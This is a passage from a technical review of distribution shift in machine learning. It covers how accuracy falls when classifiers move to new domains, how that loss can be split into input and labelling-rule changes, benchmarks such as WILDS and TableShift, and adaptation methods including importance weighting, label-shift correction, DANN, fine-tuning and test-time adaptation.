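| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these seven cases to cover a wide range, and made the last one artificially by resampling, so they are weak evidence of what is typical. The paper's wider count is better evidence. Among pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed rule caused most of the loss in 80% of cases according to the introduction, and in 87.2% according to the results section. The paper reports 169 such pairs, but that is also the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, and no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, so the percentage probably describes a smaller group.

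Changes in the labelling rule did not predominate over time. In the New York case, seven years of drift lowered performance by 6.4 points, and the changed rule explained only an eighth of that drop. Liu and colleagues found that changed inputs were prominent only in their temporal data. Those data covered one task in one state, which is too little to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to assume that drift over time resembles a move to another state.

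The R² column is useful for choosing between models. Where new inputs caused the loss, models that did well on the source data also did well on the target data. Where the labelling rule changed, source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy, and in the accident data it was practically useless. Ensembles of decision trees had high accuracy on most targets, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models did, so they were probably just better to begin with. Methods designed for robustness did well in some settings and badly in others. Using a small set of labelled target cases to choose between configurations helped more reliably.

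The benchmarks in use had made changes in the labelling rule easy to overlook. Researchers often trained a model on one demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on another from the same dataset, such as non-white women. Liu and colleagues found that in five such comparisons the transferred model made only slightly more errors than a model trained for the target group. The labelling rule was mostly the same for both groups, so a method could look robust without being tested on a change in the rule.

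Later tests on similar data gave a similar result. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the missing labels without further training. They compared it with six other models on nine datasets, six from Liu and colleagues' benchmark and three from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of 15 tasks. XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both types of shift, but its lead was smaller where only the inputs had changed. This evidence is thin, because only three of the six settings from Liu and colleagues' benchmark had mainly changed inputs, and two of those were artificial.

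### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suspect that rule changes are common in tabular data because variables that affect the label are missing. The planted change in West Virginia worked this way, as does the hidden context that Widmer and Kubat described in 1996. Suppose that, among people of a certain age, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates have jobs in every state. If 20% of them are graduates in one state and 60% in another, 46% have jobs in the first state and 58% in the second. A classifier given only age should predict "not employed" in the first state and "employed" in the second, although education has the same effect in both.

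People usually label photographs by looking at them, so the input contains nearly everything that determined the label. Someone who labels a dog as a dog in California will do the same in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues expect strong rule changes in images and text only if the labelling is very noisy. They argued this from how such data are produced and did not measure it, because their benchmark contains only tables. In the satellite experiment, the rule term was practically zero with ordinary training, which fits their account, but this is one dataset. The argument also depends on where the label comes from, not on the format of the input. A chest X-ray labelled with whether the patient survived the next year is more like a row in a table, because it leaves out much of what affects survival.

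If missing variables cause the loss of accuracy, adding them should reduce it, and in one case it did. Liu and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained in California and in Puerto Rico differed most for a group made up largely of college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, so the researchers guessed that language was involved and added English proficiency as a feature. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the changed rule had also caused most of the loss. Each rule change may have a different missing variable, which someone has to identify.

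The alternative is to collect labels, and a small number can be enough. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data, which helped more when the cases came from the group with the largest disagreement than when they were picked at random. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested even fewer labels on 7,650 moves between US states. They wrote each row out in words and used a language model to convert it into a list of numbers, hoping its general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables. A small network then made the prediction from these numbers. This alone did not consistently improve robustness. Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled cases from the target state added 1.2 points on average in the public insurance task and 5.4 points in the 500 worst moves. The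 gain was larger where the rule had changed more.

### Limits of the split

How much of a loss is attributed to the changed rule depends partly on which inputs one averages over. In the invented example, the closure affected only older adults, who were a fifth of the source, half of the shared mix and four fifths of the target. DISDE averages over the shared mix, so it attributes 5 of the 23 points to the rule. The figure would be 2 points if averaged over the source's inputs and 8 if averaged over the target's, and all three figures are valid. Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments with other definitions of the shared distribution and mostly got similar results. They advise against one version, in which inputs count as shared only above a chosen cut-off, because its results depended heavily on the cut-off.

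The choice of features matters at least as much. The loss in Maryland counted as a rule change only when education was missing from the features, and the loss on satellite images counted as an input change or a rule change depending on which network computed the features. A split therefore describes a shift only as it appears in a particular set of features. Developers can use this to test for label shift by running DISDE with the label in place of the inputs.

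The rule term can be near zero even if the rule changed, because it is an average, and worse performance on some inputs can cancel out better performance on others. The method also needs enough labels from the target to estimate error rates, though not necessarily enough to train a model. It works only with measures that average over single cases, such as accuracy, so it can't be used with AUC.

The method is least informative where source and target do not overlap. If the source town had contained no older adults, the shared distribution would have contained only students. The method would then have attributed every extra error on older adults to unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the closure had caused it. Without source data on older adults, nobody can know what the old rule for them was. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* treats this as a flaw in the usual definition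 of concept shift, which leaves the shift undefined for such inputs and therefore impossible to estimate. The paper proposes a replacement that stays well defined and an algorithm, DataShifts, that estimates it from finite samples.

Some practitioners diagnose the cause by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) applies this approach to credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The procedure tests first whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does. It attributes any remaining decline to deterioration of the model itself, interpreted as concept drift. But any error in the first two steps also ends up in that remainder, so a lender could look for a change in the labelling rule that never happened.

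### Tracing the loss to single variables

Finding that changed inputs caused most of a loss doesn't show which inputs were responsible. Feng and colleagues consider a hospital algorithm that predicts readmission. It was developed on patients in general and does badly on those with heart failure. They first split the loss into three parts: a change in baseline variables such as age, a change in the other variables (here diagnosis codes) among patients with the same baseline, and a change in the labelling rule. They measure the rule's part over the target's inputs, which would give 8 points rather than 5 in the invented example.

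They then divide the second and third parts among the individual variables. For each set of variables, they estimate how well a shift in those variables alone would explain the change in performance from one group of patients to another. Each variable's share is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory, which is the average improvement in the explanation when that variable is added to each possible set of the others. The method also gives confidence intervals, which matter when target labels are scarce.

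A hospital could use the result to choose between repairs that the coarse split cannot distinguish. If a few diagnoses account for most of the loss, heart failure patients may actually have those conditions more often, in which case retraining is the natural response. Or doctors may document the conditions differently for these patients, in which case it could be better to fix the record-keeping. Earlier methods of this kind needed a complete causal diagram of the variables or strong assumptions about the form of the model. Feng and colleagues need neither, but when they shift only some diagnoses, they have to assume that those come before the others in the causal order. That is reasonable for a family history of disease, but much less obvious for two conditions that can each cause the other.

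## How much accuracy is lost when a classifier moves to a new domain?

Published losses range from about one percentage point to more than 30. Most researchers report the shift gap, which is the score on held-out source data minus the score on target data. Much of the variation comes from how they chose the target data and what they measured on it, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the study's design.

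### A new test set for ImageNet

Classifiers can lose accuracy even on a careful copy of their original test set. Researchers have long compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered new test photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. Existing classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

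Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point. Another suspect was the years that researchers had spent tuning models to the old test set. In that case newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. (A tuning effect that cost every model the same amount would not show up this way, and Recht and colleagues could not rule it out.)

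The remaining explanation for the loss was the photographs themselves. Workers had looked at grids of candidates and picked those that showed a given class, so each photograph had a selection rate, the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Where the average selection rate was 93%, the classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73% they scored 11.8 points lower. The 11.8-point drop is the headline figure because that set's selection rate was closest to the original's 71%. It is still unclear why its photographs were so much harder. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the new images that classifiers got wrong most often were not significantly harder for people.

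### Moves chosen because accuracy fell

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Five of its results for ordinary training follow, in percent.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison score | Target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Animal species in a photograph | Camera | Macro-F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
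| Land use in a satellite image | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Next method or class name in code | Code repository | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Toxic comment | Demographic group | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity for one class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

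The largest gap in the table is between accuracy over all comments and accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Every group was in the training data, so this gap does not reflect a move to a new domain. The satellite figure also depends on measuring accuracy in the worst region. Cai and colleagues averaged over all images in the same benchmark and found a loss of 7.4 points.

These figures also don't measure the accuracy lost in a typical move, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large losses and left out others where performance barely fell, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the sentiment of Yelp reviews by new users. A hospital or company planning to move a classifier to a new domain does not know beforehand whether the loss will be large or small.

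The measured loss also depends on the comparison score, because the target domain may be harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to tell apart where farmers plant densely. Suppose a detector scores 80% on European fields and 65% on North American ones, but a detector trained with North American images would reach only 70% there. Then only 5 of the 15 points lost are due to the move. Koh and colleagues therefore argue for testing both the original model and one trained with target data on the target domain. They did so for the satellite images, but this takes many labelled target cases. For the tumour images, they compared with held-out data from the training hospitals, so the 22.9 points include any difference in difficulty between the hospitals.

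A more recent result for text shows a smaller gap than most of these. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, found a gap of 8.4 points for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B when the test data came from a dataset left out of training.

### Tables, and the choice of measure

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* also selected its 15 tasks for having a gap in accuracy between domains. Tree ensembles tuned to each task lost 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region of the United States, about 6 when predicting sepsis in patients with a different length of stay, and 34.5 when predicting whether pupils at new schools would get their next answer right. Gaps tended to be larger where class frequencies had changed more (correlation 0.71).

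In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including TabPFN v2, on three of these tasks. All nine are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks. The AUC gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060.

- **Voting** (predicting turnout in the South after training on the rest of the country) had the smallest losses. All but one of the models tested had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 before the move. Two of the nine were too expensive to run on it.
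- **HELOC** (predicting whether borrowers repay a home equity credit line) came in between, starting from 0.70 to 0.74.
- **Childhood Lead** (predicting raised blood lead in children from households at a different poverty level) had the largest losses.

Loza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that label shift is the most important kind of shift, although HELOC is their label-shift task. They also write that every model lost performance on every dataset, but they report slight gains (negative gaps) for some. Sampling error may partly explain these inconsistencies, because the differences are small. HELOC has only 278 in-domain test cases, so an AUC of 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, as much as the largest gap in the study. The ranking of the three tasks is therefore weak evidence about which shifts reduce performance most.

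The same three tasks rank differently when measured by accuracy. The tree ensembles lost 22.6 points on HELOC, 5.1 on Childhood Lead and 2.6 on Voting. The two studies used different models, but the difference in measure probably explains more of the contrast. AUC does not depend on class frequencies, and the largest change on HELOC was in class frequencies. A lender who used AUC alone would think the model had transferred well, even though a fixed threshold for granting credit was producing far more mistakes.

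### Blood cells under another microscope

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found much larger losses. They took 15 encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left them unchanged ("frozen"). They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output to sort white blood cells into five types, using 10,298 images from one make of scanner. They then tested the classifiers on three datasets from other laboratories and equipment, one of which included smartphone photographs.

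Macro-F1 was between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the first dataset. On the other datasets it fell by 34 to 72% according to the abstract, or by 29 to 75% when calculated from the scores of single encoders. Because the starting scores were close to 1, these percentages are almost the same as the losses in points on a 100-point scale. The two measures differ more when the starting score is lower. For example, the camera-trap classifiers in WILDS lost 16 points, which was 34% of their starting score.

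Some of the errors were concentrated in one wrong class. With one encoder, DinoBloom-B, the classifier identified only 16% of lymphocytes in the dataset MLL23 and labeled 57% of them as neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. The classifiers also stayed confident, and the average difference between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.4 points to 35.

In-domain scores were a poor guide to which encoder to choose. DinoBloom-L, the best on the original dataset, came tenth of 15 on MLL23, with 0.552 against 0.704 for the winner. Picking it would have cost 15 points there and 6 on the smartphone dataset, but nothing on the third, where it was again the best. (The test used smaller images than DinoBloom-L's default. At the default size it ranked in the middle.)

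### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the target domain against its accuracy in the source domain. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² was 0.996 for the new ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.88 among pretrained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. In the cases they checked, changing the training set size or training time moved a model along the line but not off it.

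The line appears after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, then Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − 0.5, and models with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy in the source get about 63%, 78% and 87% in the target. Their gaps are 17, 12 and 8 points, although all three faced the same shift. A smaller gap can therefore mean a better model, which is another reason not to compare gaps between studies that used different models.

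Recht and colleagues had offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty t and every model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the new scale, a model's accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of its skill, so models' accuracies on one test set are a linear function of their accuracies on another. If the test sets differ only in average difficulty, a is 1, and b is negative when the target is harder. They presented this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The argument assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all.

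Where target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, a buyer with no labels from the new setting can pick the model with the best source score and expect it to be the best in the target too, though less accurate than it was in the source. TableShift found a similar trend for tabular data, with a correlation of 0.81. That figure pools 15 tasks, so some of the correlation may only reflect that some tasks are easy in both domains. For single moves between states, Liu and colleagues found an R² as low as 0.04 where the labelling rule had changed.

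### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass they stand on and camels by the sand. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) mentions snow behind wolves, and rulers that doctors had placed beside malignant skin lesions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that a rare word can be a shortcut in text.

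Suppose 95% of the animals in the source photographs stand on their usual ground. A classifier that looks only at the ground is right 95% of the time, and one that looks only at the animal is right 90% of the time. In a target where 30% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 30% and the second's stays at 90%. Testing on held-out source data would have favoured the first classifier, even though it does worse in the target. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an extreme shortcut to medical data and reversed it in the test set. Models with ordinary training did worse than chance, and the paper reports that they had come to rely on the shortcut completely.

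Classifiers can find many shortcuts in hospital images, because scanners and staining methods leave traces in them. If one hospital sees more serious cases, the traces of its scanner predict disease until the classifier is used at another hospital. A 2018 study by Zech and colleagues on detecting pneumonia across hospitals is often cited for this problem.

Sharma and Tapadiva found that a linear classifier could use the encoders' outputs to identify which of four blood-cell datasets an image came from 99.7% of the time (chance was 25%). It identified the cell type only 89% of the time. When they removed the three directions in the outputs that best separated the datasets and retrained, macro-F1 on the other datasets rose by 0.063 on average and in-domain performance did not change, which suggests that the classifiers had relied to some extent on traces of the scanner. But this recovered only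 a small part of the loss, and how easily the scanner could be identified from an encoder's outputs had almost no relation to how much performance that encoder lost.

### Where the line fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in the WILDS tumour images. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

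The relation can also reverse, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse in the target domain. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks, all pretrained on the same tumour images, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that scored higher at the training hospitals scored lower at the new one. The differences in source accuracy were tiny, but the pattern became obvious once they trained extra classifiers to rely on different features from one another. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

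The experiment also showed how earlier work had missed the reversal. Plotting all ten networks together, using only the models trained for ten passes, produced a vertical band of points that hid it. Because of the reversal, a developer who stops training at the best source score may stop too late.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to cause a reversal. The blood-cell results are a different sort of failure, because all 15 encoders scored within two points of each other in-domain, and those differences were too small to base a prediction on.

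Source and target accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole target dataset but negatively correlated on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The models' source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the target images with the most negative correlation and found a set of 55,000, or 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

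Because a search like this tends to find something, the researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. They also found that random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. In a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the search found a reversal in only 6% of the images, so the method does not produce a large reversed subset in every dataset. The correlation does not measure how steeply accuracy fell, however. The whole dataset showed a strong positive trend, so accuracy on the other 23% of X-rays must have risen enough to outweigh the fall on the 77%, which suggests that the fall was fairly shallow.

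Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, infer that most of the leading benchmarks cannot test whether removing shortcuts helps. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the source domain also tend to be more accurate in the target. If the move to the target made a shortcut misleading, models that relied on it would do better in the source and worse in the target, so there would be no such strong positive correlation. This limitation would explain why ordinary training so often beats methods designed to avoid shortcuts.

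The argument is sound as a point about testing those methods, but it does not show that the benchmarks are unrealistic. Shortcuts may do little harm in many real moves to a new domain, and for those moves a buyer can use the linear relationship between source and target accuracy. However, nobody can tell from source data alone whether a given move is one of them. A few hundred labelled target cases would usually show whether a model's accuracy there is 95% or 50%.

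### Domains the model had already seen

The accuracy gap also depends on whether the model saw the target domain in training. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on the sketches and paintings that researchers used to treat as unseen domains. However, its training data contained plenty of artistic renditions as well as natural photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested whether CLIP was really generalizing by training it on only natural photographs or only artistic renditions. Its performance on the other kind dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds the standard benchmarks too easy for large pretrained models, and suggests that this is because their training data already included the test domains.

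Small accuracy gaps in recent models may reflect a wider source domain, and may be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose on a target that really is new, such as images from a scanner released last month.

Pretraining on the target data doesn't guarantee a small gap either. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three blood-cell datasets that Sharma and Tapadiva used as targets, but its performance still dropped heavily on them. The only dataset missing from its pretraining was the source, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining exposure from that of the scanner. In a small side experiment, Sharma and Tapadiva took an encoder with no special training on blood cells and fine-tuned it on labelled images from one target dataset. Its macro-F1 rose by 0.28 on that dataset and by 0.15 on another that it had not been trained on.

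## When does knowledge from one domain help in another, and when does it hurt?

A classifier trained in one domain will do well in another if the two domains have similar inputs and one labelling rule works in both. Unlabelled data from the new domain can show whether the inputs are similar, but checking the labelling rule requires labels from that domain. Every adaptation method therefore either uses some of those labels or makes an assumption about them that can't be fully checked without them.

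### An upper limit on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier h can do in the target domain:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures the differences between source and target inputs that the kind of classifier in use can detect. Any two classifiers of that kind, such as two linear ones, disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions across all such pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier of that kind can achieve. If source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, target error is at most 18%.

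The proof compares h with that best joint classifier. Suppose the joint classifier is wrong on 1% of source cases and 2% of target cases, which add up to the λ of 3%. Since h is wrong on 5% of source cases, the two classifiers disagree on at most 6% of them. Their disagreement can be at most 10 points higher on target cases, or 16%. The joint classifier is wrong on 2% of target cases, so h is wrong on at most 18%.

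Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but the bound is loose because the full theorem adds a term for sampling error. For a linear classifier with nine features and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, that term alone is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound is more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for predicting an error rate.

Calculating λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error rate in the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ alone determines whether a classifier transfers. The inputs in both domains are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so d is zero. Numbers above ½ are positive in the source, and numbers below ½ are positive in the target. A classifier with its threshold at ½ can therefore make no errors in the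 source and still be wrong about every case in the target. λ is 100%, since any classifier that is right about a number in one domain is wrong about it in the other. If the target had followed the source's rule, λ would have been zero, but the unlabelled data would have looked the same.

### Reweighting the source cases

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in source and target, and R(x) the classifier's error rate on that input. Because the labelling rule is the same in both domains, so is R(x), and the target error is

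Σ q(x) R(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × R(x)

The right-hand side is an average over source cases, each weighted by q(x)/p(x). A model that minimises the weighted error on source data therefore minimises an estimate of its target error. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) credit this correction to Shimodaira (2000) in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

In the earlier invented example of predicting employment, students made up 80% of the source town and 20% of the target town. Each student gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each older adult a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With source error rates of 5% and 30%, the weighted error is

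0.80 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.20 × 4 × 30% = 25%

The actual error in the target town was 33%, 8 points above the weighted estimate. The gap arose because the employer's closure there changed the labelling rule, which no weighting of source cases could have revealed. Weighting also reduces precision. With these weights, 1,000 source cases give an estimate about as precise as 308 unweighted cases would, because a fifth of the cases carry four fifths of the weight.

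The method fails without overlap between source and target. If some kind of target input never occurs in the source, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that this problem is common with high-dimensional inputs such as images because they tend to contain details that reveal the domain but are unrelated to the label. In the blood-cell study, a classifier could almost always tell which dataset an image came from, so nearly every source image would probably get a weight close to zero, and the few exceptions would determine the result.

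### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

If only the class frequencies have changed, a classifier's own predictions are enough to estimate the new ones. Suppose a disease classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 42% of the people in a new setting. With π for prevalence, the flags consist of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy:

0.42 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π)

so π = 0.32/0.80 = 40%. With more classes there is one such equation for each, and the solution comes from inverting the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each prediction. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes that this matrix depends only on the source, so developers can measure it on held-out source data.

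Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimated class frequencies converge on the true ones under three assumptions. Features must have the same distribution within each class in both domains, the source must contain every class that occurs in the target, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For two classes, the last condition requires only that the classifier flag sick and healthy people at different rates. A poor classifier can meet it, but the less accurate the classifier is, the more it magnifies sampling error. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, an error of 2 points in the share of people flagged becomes an error of 2.5 points in the estimated prevalence. At 60% sensitivity and specificity, it becomes 10 points.

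Once the prevalence is known, developers can retrain the model with weights of 0.40/0.10 = 4 for sick people and 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 for healthy ones. (The idea is older than machine learning. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had described a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.)

The assumption that each class looks the same across domains is most plausible when the label causes the features. For example, an outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. If a covariate shift caused the 42% flag rate instead, and the true prevalence were about 22%, the correction would still estimate a prevalence of 40%.

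### Making the domains look alike

DANN, the domain-adversarial network that Cai and colleagues tested on satellite images, requires less of the original inputs. A part of the network called the discriminator predicts from the features which domain an input came from. Training adjusts the features so that the discriminator fails while the label predictions stay accurate on source cases. This reduces the source error and the divergence, the two quantities in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that developers can estimate without target labels, but it does nothing to keep λ small.

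Matching the features can make λ larger. In Zhao and colleagues' example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that calls everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. Adding 1 to each source input and subtracting 1 from each target input makes the two sets of inputs identical, but it also produces the opposite labelling rules described above and raises λ to 100%.

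Matching feature distributions perfectly across domains always causes errors when class frequencies differ, because the classifier then flags the same share of cases in both domains. If 10% of source cases and 40% of target cases are positive, its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a looser bound that also covers partly matched features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ.

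Zhao and colleagues also saw this effect in practice when they trained DANN on four transfers between datasets of handwritten and photographed digits with different class frequencies. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer would have needed target labels to find the peak and stop training there. The same explanation is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that DANN replaced a performance loss from new inputs with one from a changed labelling rule.

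### Fine-tuning on target labels

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on labelled cases from the new task or domain. If the labelling rule has changed, the model can learn the new rule directly from these labels, but there are usually few of them.

Ben-David and colleagues analysed a close relative of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from both domains at once by minimising

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

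This mixture differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the figures used earlier, that is 6.5 points if α is 0.5 and 1.3 points if α is 0.9. A higher α reduces the effect of differences between source and target, but makes the model depend more on the small target sample. In their tests on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using source data alone, target data alone, or both with every case weighted equally.

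Zeng and colleagues studied how much a few labels from the target state help in 7,650 transfers between US states. They compared how often each method won among transfers where the best method beat the runner-up by more than a point of macro-F1. The network that used language-model features won 45% of these in the public insurance task without fine-tuning and 56% after fine-tuning on 32 target cases. Its share rose from 78% to 86% in predicting whether people had moved house, but only from 85% to 86% in predicting income.

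Zeng and colleagues used 64 labels in total, because they chose the training settings with another 32 target cases. They also tried using all 64 to choose the settings, with no fine-tuning. This was clearly worse in two of the three tasks and made little difference for income. The fine-tuning technique mattered less, as updating the whole small network and updating only a small set of added weights gave similar results.

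Fine-tuning can also do harm by distorting the features a model learned in pretraining, as Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022. The model usually gets a new output layer with random weights, and the early training steps change the features to suit that layer. These changes mostly affect inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. Other inputs keep roughly their old features, which no longer fit the output layer once it has adapted to the changed features. Accuracy then rises on inputs like the fine-tuning data and can fall on others. Training the output layer first, with the features frozen, reduces the problem.

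### Adapting to unlabelled inputs during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use. A common approach, which the method Tent made popular in 2021, adjusts the model so that its predictions become more certain. It does this by minimising their entropy. For two classes and a predicted probability p, entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at complete certainty. Minimizing entropy assumes that the classes form separate clusters in the target domain and that the model already gets most cases right. If both hold, making the model's predictions more certain should move the boundary between the classes out of the clusters and into the gap between them.

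But entropy is also zero if the model assigns every input to the same class with complete certainty. Suppose a new scanner makes a disease classifier slightly too likely to output "healthy". An update that makes its predictions more certain may also switch some borderline cases to "healthy", and the next update then starts from a more one-sided model. Each update lowers the entropy, but if this continues until the classifier labels every patient healthy, and 40% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 60% and it detects none of the ill patients.

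Collapse is more likely if the model starts out confidently wrong, or if a run of inputs comes mostly from one class. Developers can limit which weights may change, or periodically restore the original model. They can also penalise a model that predicts one class too often, but that requires assuming the class frequencies in the target, which may be what has changed.

### Negative transfer

*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) gave negative transfer a precise definition by tying it to a particular algorithm:

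negative transfer gap = target error with source data − target error without source data

Transfer is negative if the gap is above zero. In the earlier hospital example, the transferred classifier has 80% accuracy and the local one has 85%, so the gap is 5 points. Both errors must come from the same algorithm. Otherwise, an algorithm that ignored the source data could count as a case of negative transfer merely because a better algorithm existed.

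Developers with no target labels cannot compute the gap, as *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) points out, but they also have less reason to worry about it. Their alternative to transfer is guessing, and *Deep transfer learning for image classification* argues that even a bad transfer method should beat that. With plenty of labelled target data, a model trained only on that data may already be good, so transfer is more likely to hurt performance.

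*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that, in a simplified linear model, whether transfer helps does not depend on the number of labeled target cases. The transfer method pulls the new model's weights towards those of the source model, whereas ordinary regularized training pulls them towards zero. More target cases weaken the effect of either pull, but they do not change whether the source weights or zero are closer to the right answer. So the number of target cases may affect how much transfer helps or hurts more than whether it helps, at least when developers can tune the strength of the pull. Methods without that control can still become harmful as target cases accumulate.

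The same paper proves that the source model with the lowest error on its own task is generally not the best one to transfer from. In its experiments with neural networks on images and text, the best source model for transfer always had stronger regularization than the best model for the source task. A developer who picks a pretrained model by its score on the source task may therefore lose some of the benefit of transfer.

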